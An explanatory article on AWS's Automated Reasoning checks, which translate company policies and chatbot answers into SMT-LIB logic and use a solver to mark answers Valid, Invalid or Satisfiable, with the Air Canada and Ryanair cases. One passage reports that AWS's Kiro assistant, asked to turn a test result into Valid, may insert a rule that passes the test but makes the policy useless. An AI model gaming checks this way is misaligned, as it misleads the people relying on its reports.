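# Automated reasoning checks on language-model answers: how they work, who buys them, and whether they could lead to richer formal models

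## What these products do and the logic behind them

Automated reasoning checks use formal logic to test a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. The company supplies a document, such as a refund policy or the criteria for a mortgage. Software translates the document into logical formulas, and later translates each of the chatbot's answers the same way. A solver, a program that searches for contradictions, then works out whether the answer follows from the rules. The best-documented product is Automated Reasoning checks (ARc) from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business. AWS sells it as part of Bedrock Guardrails, a set of safeguards for software built on large language models, the AI systems behind most current chatbots.

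Language models sometimes state falsehoods as fluently as facts, a failure the industry calls hallucination. If the falsehood is about a company's own rules, a customer may spend money because of it, and the company may have to reimburse the customer.

### The Air Canada case

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website that day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot said that a customer could claim its reduced fare for bereaved relatives after travelling by sending in a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page on the same website that ruled out bereavement claims after travel. Moffatt bought tickets there and back, applied for the refund within days, and exchanged emails with the airline over the winter. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative conceded that the chatbot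 had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes, and tribunal member Christopher Rivers decided it in February 2024. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was on the other page. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should know which part of a website to believe. He found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

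The sum was small, but a chatbot can repeat a mistake to every customer who asks. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was running, so the case is evidence about liability but not about language models in particular. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, the technical paper on ARc by An, Bayless and colleagues at Amazon, opens with a similar example, in which an airline chatbot wrongly tells staff that a customer is due a refund.

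### Proving an answer from a rule

One rule is enough to show the logic. A full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave. In AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts*, part of the product's documentation, the rule looks like this:

`(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12)) eligibleForParentalLeave)`

The rule is written in SMT-LIB, a standard language for such formulas, which puts each operator before the terms it applies to. The arrow means "if the first part is true, so is the second". Of the rule's three variables, `isFullTime` and `eligibleForParentalLeave` are true or false, and `tenureMonths` is a whole number. Each variable has an English description, which helps the language model doing the translation match it to what people write. The variables, their descriptions and the rules make up the policy model.

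A set of formulas is satisfiable if some choice of values makes all of them true at once. The parental-leave rule by itself is easy to satisfy because it excludes only one case, a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service who is not eligible for leave. A part-time employee with three months of service satisfies the rule whether or not they are eligible.

Entailment is a stronger relation. Premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion is true in every case in which the premises are true. There may be infinitely many cases, since the rule doesn't limit the number of months, so a solver looks for a single counterexample, a case in which the rules and premises are true and the claim is false. If none exists, the claim follows. If *M* is the policy model, *P* the premises and *C* the claim, then *M* and *P* entail *C* exactly when *M* ∧ *P* ∧ ¬*C* ("*M* and *P* and not *C*") is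 unsatisfiable.

Suppose an employee tells a chatbot that they work full-time and have been with the company for 18 months, and asks whether they can take parental leave. The chatbot answers yes. The system translates this exchange into two premises, `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 18`, and one claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The solver then checks whether the rule, both premises and the negated claim, `eligibleForParentalLeave = false`, can all be true together. Because the employee is full-time and 18 is more than 12, the rule makes eligibility true, which contradicts the negated claim. This contradiction proves that the chatbot's answer follows from the policy.

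Programs that do this are called SMT solvers, short for "satisfiability modulo theories"; the theories include ordinary arithmetic. A solver treats an elementary statement such as "`tenureMonths` is more than 12" as either true or false, rather than trying one number of months after another. It searches for a combination of true and false values that satisfies the formulas, and uses a separate arithmetic procedure to discard combinations that no actual numbers could produce.

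A second search, this time with the claim itself in place of its negation, shows whether the claim could be true at all. The two searches together separate answers that the policy proves from answers that it contradicts or leaves open. Applied to the parental-leave rule, they give these results:

| What the employee has stated | Chatbot's claim | Could the claim be false? | Could it be true? | Finding |
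|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time, 18 months | Eligible | No | Yes | Valid |
| Full-time, 18 months | Not eligible | Yes | No | Invalid |
| 18 months, hours not mentioned | Eligible | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |
| Full-time, 8 months | Not eligible | Yes | Yes | Satisfiable |

A finding is the result the checker returns for one claim. ARc has several other findings for text that it cannot translate or that contradicts itself. Contradictions need separate treatment because impossible premises entail every conclusion. An and colleagues therefore have the system check whether the premises conflict with the policy before it returns Valid.

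The chatbot's "no" about the eight-month employee does not come out as Valid because the formula covers only people with more than a year's service. It leaves everyone else's position open, so the solver can find one consistent case in which the eight-month employee gets leave and another in which they do not. Most readers of an English staff handbook would take "employees with more than a year's service can have leave" to mean that other employees cannot, but a company that wants the "no" to come out as Valid has to add a rule that excludes everyone else.

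Small differences in wording matter in the same way. In AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy*, the English version of the rule requires "at least 12 months" of service, but the formula requires more than 12. An employee with exactly 12 months of service therefore qualifies for leave under the English version, but the formula does not establish this. A solver can reason correctly from either version, but it cannot determine which one the company intended.

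The rule that Air Canada's chatbot got wrong would take the same form: if the passenger has already travelled, the passenger is not eligible for a bereavement fare. The check would return Invalid if the premise was "already travelled" and the claim was "eligible". For that to happen, the airline would first have had to choose the web page as the authoritative text, and the translation would have had to capture the words about having travelled.

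### Gates and judges

A proof is useful to a company only if the company acts on it. ARc supplies a checker but leaves the customer to supply the gate, a step in a program that lets an answer or an action through only if the checker approves it. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the checks run "in detect mode only", so they return findings and the customer's own software decides whether to show the answer.

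AWS's launch post, *Prevent factual errors from LLM hallucinations with mathematically sound Automated Reasoning checks*, demonstrates the check with a fictional airline. A traveller at the airport asks to correct a misspelled surname, and the test answer is that passengers can change names at any time, even in person. The airline's policy requires an email within 24 hours of purchase. The check returns Invalid along with the rule that the answer breaks, and a few lines of sample code send that rule back to the language model with an instruction to rewrite the answer. A system that released only Valid answers would block those that contradict the policy, but also true ones that the policy model does not settle, such as the refusal to the eight-month employee.

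A simpler way to build a gate is to give the policy and the answer to a second language model and ask whether the answer complies, which engineers call "LLM-as-a-judge". *PL-Guard* (2026), a paper on a different logic-based guardrail, says the trouble with this method is that the judge has to both interpret the text and reason about what the policy implies. A mistake in either could produce a wrong verdict. ARc uses language models to interpret the text and the solver to reason about the policy.

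The division removes some errors completely. The order of logical rules doesn't change their consequences, but it can change the verdict of a language model reading the rules in English. *LPG* (2026) reports that the accuracy of DynaGuard, one such model, changed by up to 7.4 points when the researchers rearranged the list. An and colleagues also give an example about park admission in which a discount, prepaid credits and a tax interact. Two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, approved the chatbot's answer that the visitor could not afford a ticket. The solver found a way to pay that both models had missed. Those models date from 2025, so the example is weak evidence about the judges a company could use now.

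An and colleagues also object that judges depend on the same fallible models whose output they are supposed to check. The objection applies in part to ARc. AWS warns in its documentation that the translation step may contain errors, because language models perform it, and that the mathematical guarantee holds only if the translation is right. But ARc gives the models a narrower task, and people can inspect the premises, the claim and the rules behind the verdict.

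*PL-Guard* tests a logic-based guardrail whose rules carry probabilities on XSTest, a set of prompts that measures both compliance with unsafe requests and refusal of harmless ones. The unguarded model complied with unsafe requests 22.0% of the time. A language-model judge cut that to 6.0% and the guardrail cut it to 0.5%, but the guardrail refused too much in 14.4% of cases, compared with 5.2% for the judge. A language model scored these responses. The result supports separating interpretation from reasoning, although the stricter checker also refused more acceptable requests.

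### From research to a product

This division of labour predates Amazon's service. In 2023 *LINC* had a language model translate premises and conclusions into logic and left the deduction to a theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions by formal rules. Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Divide and Translate*, studied a similar arrangement with a satisfiability solver and found that language models struggled with the translation. According to An and colleagues, most earlier systems formalised the background knowledge together with the question, and did so again for each problem, whereas ARc formalises the policy once, so that experts in the subject can correct it before the company uses it for thousands of answers.

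AWS opened a preview of Automated Reasoning checks on 3 December 2024, in one American region and for customers who requested access (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports Automated Reasoning checks (Preview)*, 2024). It made the service generally available in six American and European regions on 6 August 2025, advertising "up to 99% accuracy" at detecting correct responses (*Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, 2025). On 21 November 2025, AWS added a feature that generates test questions and answers from the customer's document (*Automated Reasoning checks now include natural language test Q&A generation*, 2025). On 23 February 2026, it added references from the formal policy back to its source document (*Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document*, 2026). The service reached Australia on 16 June (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails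 adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney*, 2026). A week later, AWS introduced tools that automatically revise a policy model until it passes the customer's tests or until its variables are less ambiguous (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026). In early December 2026, AWS had a related service called Greenlight in preview, which applies automated reasoning to what AI agents do (Millward, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, 2026).

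### The larger question

Proving that an AI agent is safe would require a much more detailed formal description than checking an answer about parental leave. An agent is a system that acts through other software instead of only answering questions. To prove that an agent helping to run a power grid will never cut off a hospital, someone must first write formulas for the lines, the loads, the hospital's backup supply and everything the agent can do. This description is called a domain model, and the proof applies to the actual grid only to the extent that the model matches it. The same condition applies to systems much closer to ARc. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a checker for the requests that agents send to other software. Its guarantees depend on the formal specification and on inputs that the checker has to trust.

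Few people have paid for formal models outside mathematics, hardware and software. An and colleagues observe that efforts to translate mathematical problems into logic typically assume a background theory that someone, often a human, has already formalised. A hospital or a bank has nothing comparable to start from, and the labour has been expensive. Mike Miller, AWS's director of product management, recalled in PYMNTS's *AWS Turns to Ancient Logic to Tackle Modern AI's Hallucinations* that a single deployment of automated reasoning once occupied an "army" of specialists for at least a year, so AWS kept the method mainly for its most critical systems. He said that with generative AI it now takes minutes. That is a vendor's estimate, and it can hardly include careful review, since An and colleagues spent several person-hours correcting the formal version of one airline's refund policy. Several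 hours is still far less work than a year for a team of specialists.

Automated Reasoning checks are an early case of customers paying for formal models of something other than theorems, chips and code. Each customer needs a policy model before its first validation request, and AWS charges for every request, whatever the finding. Companies that buy a formal version of a leave policy might eventually pay for formal models of a hospital ward, a supply chain or a power grid, the sort of model that a safety proof for an agent would require. Falling costs make this more plausible. One reason for doubt is that an employer can make a leave rule true by adopting it, so the formal version has to match a document, while a model of a power grid has to match the grid itself.

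## Turning a written policy into formal rules

The formal rules for a leave policy only have to match its document, but writing them still takes work, and some documents are much easier to formalise than others. AWS asks customers for rules that state a condition and an outcome, such as a rule that refund requests must be made within 30 days of purchase. A promise to handle refunds "on a case-by-case basis" is hard to formalise because it doesn't specify which cases succeed. AWS also recommends cutting disclaimers, tables of contents and other passages without rules. For legal or narrative prose, it suggests having a language model rewrite the text as numbered if-then statements before uploading it. Someone then has to compare the new text with the original, because the model may invent rules or drop important exceptions, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*.

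The customer can send instructions along with the document that describe the chatbot, give examples of the questions people will ask and name the sections that matter. The software then automatically produces a first draft of the policy model.

### The first draft

Language models reason less reliably when a text is long or contains irrelevant passages. An and colleagues therefore split the document into passages and have a language model work through each one. The model picks out the statements it can formalise, declares the variables and custom types each statement needs, and writes the rules as SMT-LIB formulas. Its earlier declarations for a passage stay in its context, so it can reuse a variable instead of creating a second one for the same thing.

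Some of the model's output is malformed, for example because a bracket is missing or a rule uses an undeclared variable. The software sends the faulty declarations back to the model with the reason for the failure, and the model tries again. This loop repairs formulas that the solver cannot read, but it does not detect a readable formula with the wrong meaning, such as the parental-leave rule that leaves out employees with exactly 12 months of service.

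At this point each span has its own variables and rules, and the software has to combine them. Suppose the section on parental leave produced a variable called `tenureMonths` and the section on bereavement leave produced `monthsOfService`. To the solver these are unrelated numbers, so an employee could have 18 of one and 3 of the other. To find such pairs, the software converts the text of each variable into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists by cosine similarity. For two lists *a* and *b*, the formula is

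cos θ = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

The formula multiplies the matching entries of the two lists, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the length of each list, treated as an arrow in space. The result is close to 1 when the arrows point in nearly the same direction.

The software groups similar variables into clusters, replaces each cluster with a single variable and rewrites the rules to use it. Variables that share a name but belong to different clusters get new names, so if one section used `deadlineDays` for refunds and another for complaints, the two would stay separate. Finally, the software combines all the rules into one list and removes exact duplicates.

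Similar wording is only a clue to meaning, so this step may leave duplicates behind. AWS tells customers to look for pairs such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService` and merge them by hand. The step could also merge variables that mean different things. "Scheduled departure time" and "actual departure time" sound alike, but a policy model that treated them as one variable could not represent a delayed flight.

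### What the rules can express

A variable can be true or false, a whole number, a decimal number or one value from a fixed list. Rules combine variables with "and", "or", "not", "if-then", comparisons and arithmetic. For example, `(=> (> loanAmount 500000) requiresCosigner)` requires a co-signer on every loan above 500,000.

The language has no type for dates or free text, so the policy model has to represent them some other way. In one AWS example, the variable `submissionDate` holds the number of days after the deadline, with zero for work handed in on time. A variable that takes its value from a fixed list can hold only one value at a time. If the type of customer can be either `VETERAN` or `TEACHER`, the policy model cannot represent a veteran who teaches. AWS recommends separate true-or-false variables for descriptions that can apply to the same person.

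The language also leaves out quantifiers, the logical forms of "every" and "some". An and colleagues argue that regulatory policies rarely need complicated quantifiers because they are written for people to read. That is plausible for a refund policy, where the variables describe one passenger and one flight, but less so for a rule like "no more than two people in any team may be on leave in the same week", which concerns every team and all its members. A company could add a variable for the number of colleagues already on leave, but something outside the solver would have to count them. In a model of a power grid, "every hospital has a working supply" would need a separate copy of the rule for each hospital.

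Solvers handle arithmetic most easily when it is linear, which means rules can add variables and multiply them by fixed numbers but not by each other. In An and colleagues' park example, the low-season price is 75% of the regular fee, which is linear. The rule would be non-linear if it multiplied an unknown discount rate by an unknown fee. The rule language permits such products, but no procedure can solve every non-linear problem over the whole numbers, and solvers may run for a long time without finding an answer. AWS warns that non-linear rules, such as those with exponents, may time out or return a finding called TooComplex.

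Some passages are hard to formalise even though the formal language could express them. An and colleagues list numerical tables, cross-references and implicit assumptions as examples. A cell in a table of compensation amounts means nothing without its row and column headings. AWS suggests rewriting complex tables as sentences. Similarly, a clause that applies "the conditions in section 4" can't be interpreted if section 4 is in another span.

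An and colleagues also list implicit timing as a problem. A policy might offer a discount to "students" without stating whether the customer must be a student when buying the ticket or when travelling. A person may guess correctly from context, but a formula has to encode one reading or have a variable for each.

### Exceptions and bare assertions

Written policies often begin with a general rule and list the exceptions later, and people understand that an exception overrides the rule. In ARc's logic, all the rules apply at once and none takes priority, so an exception has to be written into the conditions of the rule it limits. An and colleagues mention that Catala, a programming language for legislation, has built-in support for general rules with exceptions.

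Their study of Ryanair's refund policy shows what happens when the software misses an exception. The document begins by refusing refunds to passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated. Later it lists special circumstances in which they may get one after all. From these passages the software extracted two rules:

`(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel)) (not isRefundEligible))`

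`(=> (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING) isRefundEligible)`

One test question came from a passenger whom the airline had denied boarding on a flight that operated without them. The test answer was that they could have a refund. The premises meet the conditions of both rules, so the first rule makes the passenger ineligible and the second makes them eligible. Because both can't be true, the check returned Impossible, which means that the premises contradict the policy model or each other. It also returned the two rules responsible.

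Each rule is a fair translation of its own passage, and the fault appears only when they meet. One repair is to add a condition to the first rule, so that it applies only if the reason was not denied boarding:

`(=> (and didFlightOperate (not didPassengerTravel) (not (= flightDisruptionReason DENIED_BOARDING))) (not isRefundEligible))`

The other special circumstances need the same treatment. This repair also changes the findings for passengers who do not mention why they missed the flight. The answer "no refund" would have been Valid for them before the repair, but it is now Satisfiable because they might have been denied boarding. This is correct, but it means the chatbot has to ask another question.

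A bare assertion is a rule with no "if" part, such as `(= eligibleForParentalLeave true)`. A language model might produce one from a sentence like "Our employees enjoy parental leave". The solver treats it as true of everyone. Suppose the policy model also contains a correct rule that part-time employees are ineligible:

`(=> (not isFullTime) (not eligibleForParentalLeave))`

When a part-time employee asks about leave, the premise is `isFullTime = false`. The if-then rule makes the employee ineligible and the assertion makes them eligible, so the check returns Impossible whatever the chatbot answered. It would also return Impossible if the employee asked about something else the policy covers, because the rules together entail that everyone works full-time.

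The same assertion can also lead to wrong approvals. If the language model answers that a full-time employee with two months of service qualifies, the check returns Valid, because the assertion makes everyone eligible. AWS calls bare assertions the most damaging of the common mistakes because they turn whole categories of input into Impossible findings. A wrong Valid result seems worse, because the company will probably send that answer to the employee.

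AWS does recommend bare assertions for limits that always hold, such as a credit score between 300 and 850. Without this rule, the solver might find a counterexample with a score of 2,000, and an answer that is right for every real customer would not be marked Valid. Even these limits need thought, since one of AWS's examples, `(>= accountBalance 0)`, would make an overdrawn bank account impossible.

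### Checking the draft

AWS gives customers several ways to find such mistakes. The first is a linter, a program that looks for structural faults without information about what the policy should achieve. Its quality report lists conflicting rules, unused variables, unused values in fixed lists, and groups of rules that share no variables with the rest. Unused variables matter because the language models that later translate answers may use one by mistake. A separate group may cover a separate topic, or the software may have failed to merge two variables.

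The linter can find a conflict, but people still have to choose how to fix it. In AWS's *Troubleshoot and refine your Automated Reasoning policy*, one rule makes all full-time employees eligible for leave and another makes everyone with six months of service or less ineligible. The rules conflict for a full-time employee with three months of service. AWS suggests merging them into one rule that grants leave to full-time employees with more than six months. This removes the conflict, but like the parental-leave rule, the merged rule makes nobody ineligible, so the check would rate a correct answer denying leave to the three-month employee only Satisfiable. Narrowing the first rule and keeping the second would avoid both problems.

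A policy model can be consistent and still describe the wrong policy, so someone who knows the subject has to read it. Specialists can read the SMT-LIB formulas. For everyone else, the software displays the rules in structured English by filling in fixed templates such as "if … then …". An and colleagues chose templates over a language model so that the English could not contain anything the formula lacks. Reviewers can ask for corrections in ordinary English, and a language model then revises the formulas. An and colleagues consider careful reading of every rule a strong check, but a difficult one when many complex rules interact.

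The fidelity report helps with this reading by breaking the source document into numbered statements, each with a single fact, and linking every rule and variable to the statements that support it. It also scores the policy model from 0 to 1 on coverage, meaning how much of the document it represents, and on accuracy, meaning how faithfully its rules represent the document. Each rule also has its own accuracy score, with a written justification.

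A reviewer can use the report to find statements with no rules attached, which the software may have missed, and rules with no statement behind them, which the language model may have inferred. The scores are less informative than these links. AWS describes the scores in words rather than with a formula, and the written justifications suggest that a language model does the grading, so a high accuracy score doesn't prove that the translation is right. Coverage can also be low for a harmless reason, for example if half the document is company history.

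### Tests, and what can go wrong with them

The other way to check a policy model is to test it on cases. The solver can generate these by finding values that satisfy the rules. For the parental-leave rule, it might produce a part-time employee with three months of service who is eligible for leave. The customer then decides whether this could really happen. If not, a rule is missing. AWS's *Minimize AI hallucinations and deliver up to 99% verification accuracy* (2025) recommends that customers who are not experts in logic start with these scenarios.

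Customers can also write a test as a question and answer in English and state which finding they expect. If a generated scenario gives the wrong result, the fault must be in the policy model, because the scenario is already in logical form. A test in English can also fail because the question and answer were mistranslated into logic.

According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy refinement in Amazon Bedrock*, customers called the cycle of testing and editing the biggest source of friction in building a policy. A tool that AWS introduced in June 2026 automates part of this cycle. It takes the current policy model, the source document and any comments from the customer, and proposes a change. It then simulates the customer's saved tests and adjusts the proposal if the tests that were failing still fail. This usually takes one to a few minutes. The customer sees the changed rules and each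 test's result before and after the change, then accepts or rejects the whole proposal.

AWS illustrates the tool with a chatbot that grants parental leave to a part-time employee with eight months of service. The expected result is Invalid, but the test returns Valid because the policy model grants leave after six months and has no rule about part-time work. In a comment, the customer requests a rule that excludes part-time employees. The old rule must change too, because otherwise it would make the employee eligible while the new rule made them ineligible, and the test would return Impossible.

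A tool that revises rules until the tests pass may find a bad way to pass them. AWS warns about this in *Use Kiro CLI with an Automated Reasoning policy*. Kiro is its AI assistant for programmers, and the sample policy covers whether a teacher should accept a piece of homework. When asked to change a test result from Satisfiable to Valid, Kiro may propose a bare assertion that no homework is ever acceptable, which passes the test but makes the policy useless. AWS advises customers to compare fidelity reports before and after automatic refinement, and to treat a fall in the accuracy score as a warning. Customers could also withhold some tests from the tool and run them only at the end.

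### Ryanair's refund policy

An and colleagues measured what human correction adds by formalising Ryanair's policy twice. The software produced one version on its own. For the other, people spent several person-hours using the tools to revise the draft. The researchers then tested both versions on 62 items, drawn about equally from sentences in the policy, questions and answers from a language model, and questions and answers from three people. They determined the correct labels by hand.

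Findings of Impossible consistently pointed to conflicting rules in the policy model, often because the software had missed an exception. When the checker could not translate an item, or its translations disagreed, the model usually needed a new variable or a better description of an existing one.

Other problems were in the policy itself. It did not specify what happens if a relative dies on the day of travel rather than before it. It offered refunds for delays of at least five hours but did not make clear whether passengers who took the delayed flight could claim a refund. The software cannot resolve these questions because the answers depend on what the airline intended.

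| Result on 62 items | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers approved | 11 of 44 | 20 of 44 |
| Other answers wrongly approved | 2 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Soundness | 96.8% | 100% |
| Recall | 25% | 45.5% |

Soundness here is Amazon's own measure, one minus the share of all checked answers that the system wrongly approves. Recall is the share of correct answers that it approves. The paper also gives a false-positive rate of 8.7% for the uncorrected version, but its counts of two wrong approvals among 18 answers make 11.1%.

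The whole gain in soundness comes from two items that only the uncorrected version got wrong. If correction made no difference, and each mistake was equally likely to occur in either version, both would occur in the uncorrected version a quarter of the time. A clean result on 62 items also doesn't show that wrong approvals never happen. Even if the items were a random sample, a system that wrongly approved 4.7% of all answers would have about a one in twenty chance of making no wrong approvals in 62 answers. A system that approved about 15% of the answers it should not have approved would have the same chance of approving none of the 18 such answers in the test.

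The items were not a random sample, either. About a third were sentences from the policy itself, which are probably easier to check than a customer's account of a missed flight. The researchers also ran some of the tests while correcting the rules. They held back only about a third of the items, about 20, which could not have influenced the corrections, and the published results do not separate these from the rest.

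Recall rose because the corrected version approved nine more correct answers, which is harder to attribute to chance. This suggests that a few hours of expert attention made this policy model more useful, though it still failed to approve 24 of the 44 correct answers.

### Size

An and colleagues also ran the software on a real 274-page document with about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) per page. It produced 600 custom types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, and these numbers grew smoothly with the length of the text. The run shows that the procedure can process a long document, but it does not measure whether the rules are right. Software that misread every page could produce equally smooth growth. Checking the rules would be a large job, because they form more than a million pairs, any of which could conflict as the two Ryanair rules did.

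The public service would not accept a policy model of that size. The table compares the model's size with the limits in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas*, as of May 2026, and with the higher limits in AWS's technical reference page *AutomatedReasoningPolicyDefinition*.

| Per policy | Quota | Maximum in the technical reference | 274-page run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 500 | 1,500 | 1,467 |
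| Variables | 200 | 600 | 1,968 |
| Custom types | 50 | 150 | 600 |

According to the quota page, customers cannot get these three limits raised. The technical maximums are exactly three times as high, but the 274-page model also exceeds two of those.

AWS also gives conflicting limits on the size of the source document. At the launch in August 2025, it advertised support for up to 122,880 tokens, or as many as 100 pages, and the quota page still lists that token limit. The newer user guide, as of July 2026, limits a document to 5 MB and 50,000 characters, including the content of images and tables. At about four characters to a token, that is roughly a tenth of the older limit. Under the newer limit, the 274-page document would need about eleven uploads.

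Customers can split a long document and merge the pieces into one policy, but the quotas on rules and variables still apply to the total. They can create up to 100 policies in an account. A guardrail, the configuration that an application calls to check an answer, can use only two, according to AWS's *GuardrailAutomatedReasoningPolicyConfig*. AWS advises customers to stay well below these limits, begin with a single section of a document and keep each policy to one subject, because it considers ten well-tested rules more useful than a hundred untested ones.

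## Checking an answer and acting on the result

Once a policy model is in use, the customer's application sends the chatbot's answers to the checker, usually together with the questions. Several language models translate each exchange into the policy model's variables. The solver compares their translations and tests them against the rules.

### From text to premises and claims

Suppose an employee writes, "I'm full-time and I've been here for two years. Can I take parental leave?" and the chatbot answers, "Yes, you are eligible for parental leave." The application can label the question as the user's text and the answer as the chatbot's. The language models sort the statements into premises and claims as they translate, because an answer may contain conditions of its own. According to AWS's *Integrate Automated Reasoning checks in your application*, the labels do not determine how the statements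 are sorted. In An and colleagues' example, "Since you have at least $50, you can enter the park", the first half of the sentence becomes a premise and the second half a claim.

The models can use only the variables in the policy model. For the employee's question, they should produce the premises `isFullTime = true` and `tenureMonths = 24`, and the claim `eligibleForParentalLeave = true`. The employee wrote "two years", so the models have to use the English description of `tenureMonths` to work out that it needs a number of months. AWS considers these descriptions the most important factor in accurate translation. The description "How long the employee has worked" does not give the unit. AWS's improved version specifies complete months of continuous employment, with two years converted to 24 months and a value of 0 for new hires.

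### Comparing the translations

A single language model might still get this wrong, so ARc has several models translate the same text independently. An and colleagues used three. The solver then gives each pair of premises and claim a confidence score, which is the share of translations that support it. If *T*₁ to *T*ₖ are the *k* translations, *P* the premises and *C* the claim, the score is

confidence(*P*, *C*) = (number of translations *T*ᵢ for which *T*ᵢ ⊨ (*P* ⇒ *C*) and *T*ᵢ ⊭ ¬*P*) / *k*

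The symbol ⊨ means "entails" and ⊭ means "does not entail", so a translation supports a pair if it entails "if *P*, then *C*" and does not rule *P* out. Without the second condition, a translation that ruled out *P* would support any claim, because impossible premises entail every conclusion.

Suppose two of the three models correctly write 24 months, but the third overlooks the unit and writes 2. The scores are then as follows:

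| Translation | Produced by | Confidence | Finding if checked alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time with 24 months of service, so eligible | Two models | 2/3 | Valid |
| Full-time with 2 months of service, so eligible | One model | 1/3 | Satisfiable |

The customer sets the minimum score a translation needs. The default in An and colleagues' system is 3/3, so neither translation qualifies and the checker returns TranslationAmbiguous, along with both translations and a case that is possible under one but not the other. Here, that case could be a full-time employee with 24 months of service who is not eligible. The first translation rules this out, but the second allows it because it covers only people with two months of service.

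With three models, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. AWS's documentation gives 0.9 and 0.5 as examples of a high and a low threshold, which would require all three models or any two to agree. At 0.5, the checker would return a Valid finding for the correct translation in the example. But it would also return a TranslationAmbiguous finding for the translation that fell below the threshold. AWS advises applications to act on the worst finding they receive, so an application that did this would still treat the answer as ambiguous.

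Because the formula uses entailment, one translation can support another without being identical to it. Suppose the third model gets the 24 months right but leaves out that the employee is full-time. Its translation amounts to "anyone with 24 months of service is eligible", which entails the narrower statement about full-time employees, so the complete translation scores 3/3. The incomplete one scores only 1/3 because the narrower statement does not entail the broader one.

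The *LINC* system also translates each problem several times, but it uses a single model and takes a vote on the solver's verdicts, according to An and colleagues. The two methods can give different results. If the third model had written 20 months by mistake, the chatbot's answer would still be Valid under all three translations, so a vote on verdicts would be unanimous. ARc would detect that the translations differ and return TranslationAmbiguous. This is stricter than necessary here, since the employee qualifies either way, but it prevents the checker from approving an answer based on facts that the models translated differently.

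The confidence score measures agreement, and models can agree on a mistake. If each of three models misread one question in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, all three would misread about one in a thousand. But the models work from the same text and variable descriptions, so a vague description could mislead all three in the same way, and the true rate of shared mistakes is probably higher.

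When the models disagree too often, AWS recommends improving the policy model before lowering the threshold. Leftover duplicate variables, such as `tenureMonths` and `monthsOfService`, can cause disagreement because one model may use the first and another the second. The formula does not use the policy's rules, so even a rule that set the two variables equal would not make those translations agree. A tool AWS introduced in June 2026 automatically rewrites variable descriptions and custom types to reduce ambiguous translations. The question itself can also be ambiguous. If an employee asks "Can they take leave?" without mentioning anyone else, no variable description can establish who "they" are.

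### The seven findings

If a translation reaches the threshold, the solver tests it against the policy model. The table lists the seven possible findings in An and colleagues' order of precedence and summarises AWS's advice on each. *M* stands for the policy model.

| Finding | Condition | What AWS advises the application to do |
|---|---|---|
| TooComplex | The text or its translation exceeds the size or processing limits | Break the text into smaller parts, or show a fallback message |
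| TranslationAmbiguous | Confidence is below the threshold | Ask the user what they meant |
| NoTranslations | The models cannot express the text in the policy model's variables | Show the answer without this check, or use another filter for off-topic text |
| Impossible | *M* ⊨ ¬*P*: the policy model rules out the premises | Ask the user to clarify, and review the policy if the problem continues |
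| Invalid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ ¬*C*: the claim must be false | Rewrite the answer, and block it if several attempts fail |
| Valid | *M* ∧ *P* ⊨ *C*: the claim must be true | Show the answer and keep a record of the proof |
| Satisfiable | *M* ∧ *P* entails neither *C* nor ¬*C* | Add the missing conditions to the answer, or ask the user about them |

A Valid finding includes the rules that prove the claim, and an Invalid finding includes the rules that the claim breaks. An and colleagues say these rules are enough to verify the result independently with a theorem prover. For a Satisfiable finding, the checker returns two scenarios, one where the claim is true and one where it is false. The difference between them suggests what the answer left out. For example, if a policy requires a year of service and a completed form HR-101, an answer that mentions only the service is Satisfiable, because the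 employee may not have submitted the form.

A finding can also carry a warning that part of the translation is true or false regardless of the policy. For example, the answer "You are either eligible for leave or you are not" would meet the condition for Valid under any policy, even though it would not help the employee.

An answer with several claims can produce several findings. AWS suggests ranking them, from worst to best, as TranslationAmbiguous, Impossible, Invalid, Satisfiable and Valid, and using the worst as the result for the whole answer. One false claim is then enough to hold back an otherwise correct answer.

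AWS's guidance is less consistent about NoTranslations. The sample code in its integration guide ranks this finding as less serious than Valid, so an answer with one proved claim and one sentence that the models could not translate counts as Valid overall. But on the concepts page, AWS advises customers to treat untranslated text as a warning sign. The sample code's ranking is reasonable if the untranslated sentence is "Have a nice day", but it could also let through a claim about leave for which the policy model has no variable. The finding lists the passages that the models failed to translate, and checking them before showing the answer would be safer.

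### The park-admission example

An and colleagues illustrate the Satisfiable finding with a made-up park. Regular admission costs $50, and the low-season fee is 75% of that. Visitors over 65 get a 40% discount, but any discount adds a $10 processing fee. Visitors can also pay up to half of their admission with credits, which cost $0.60 each, come in packs of five, and are worth $1 each at the gate. Visitors who use credits can get a discount of at most 25%. A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

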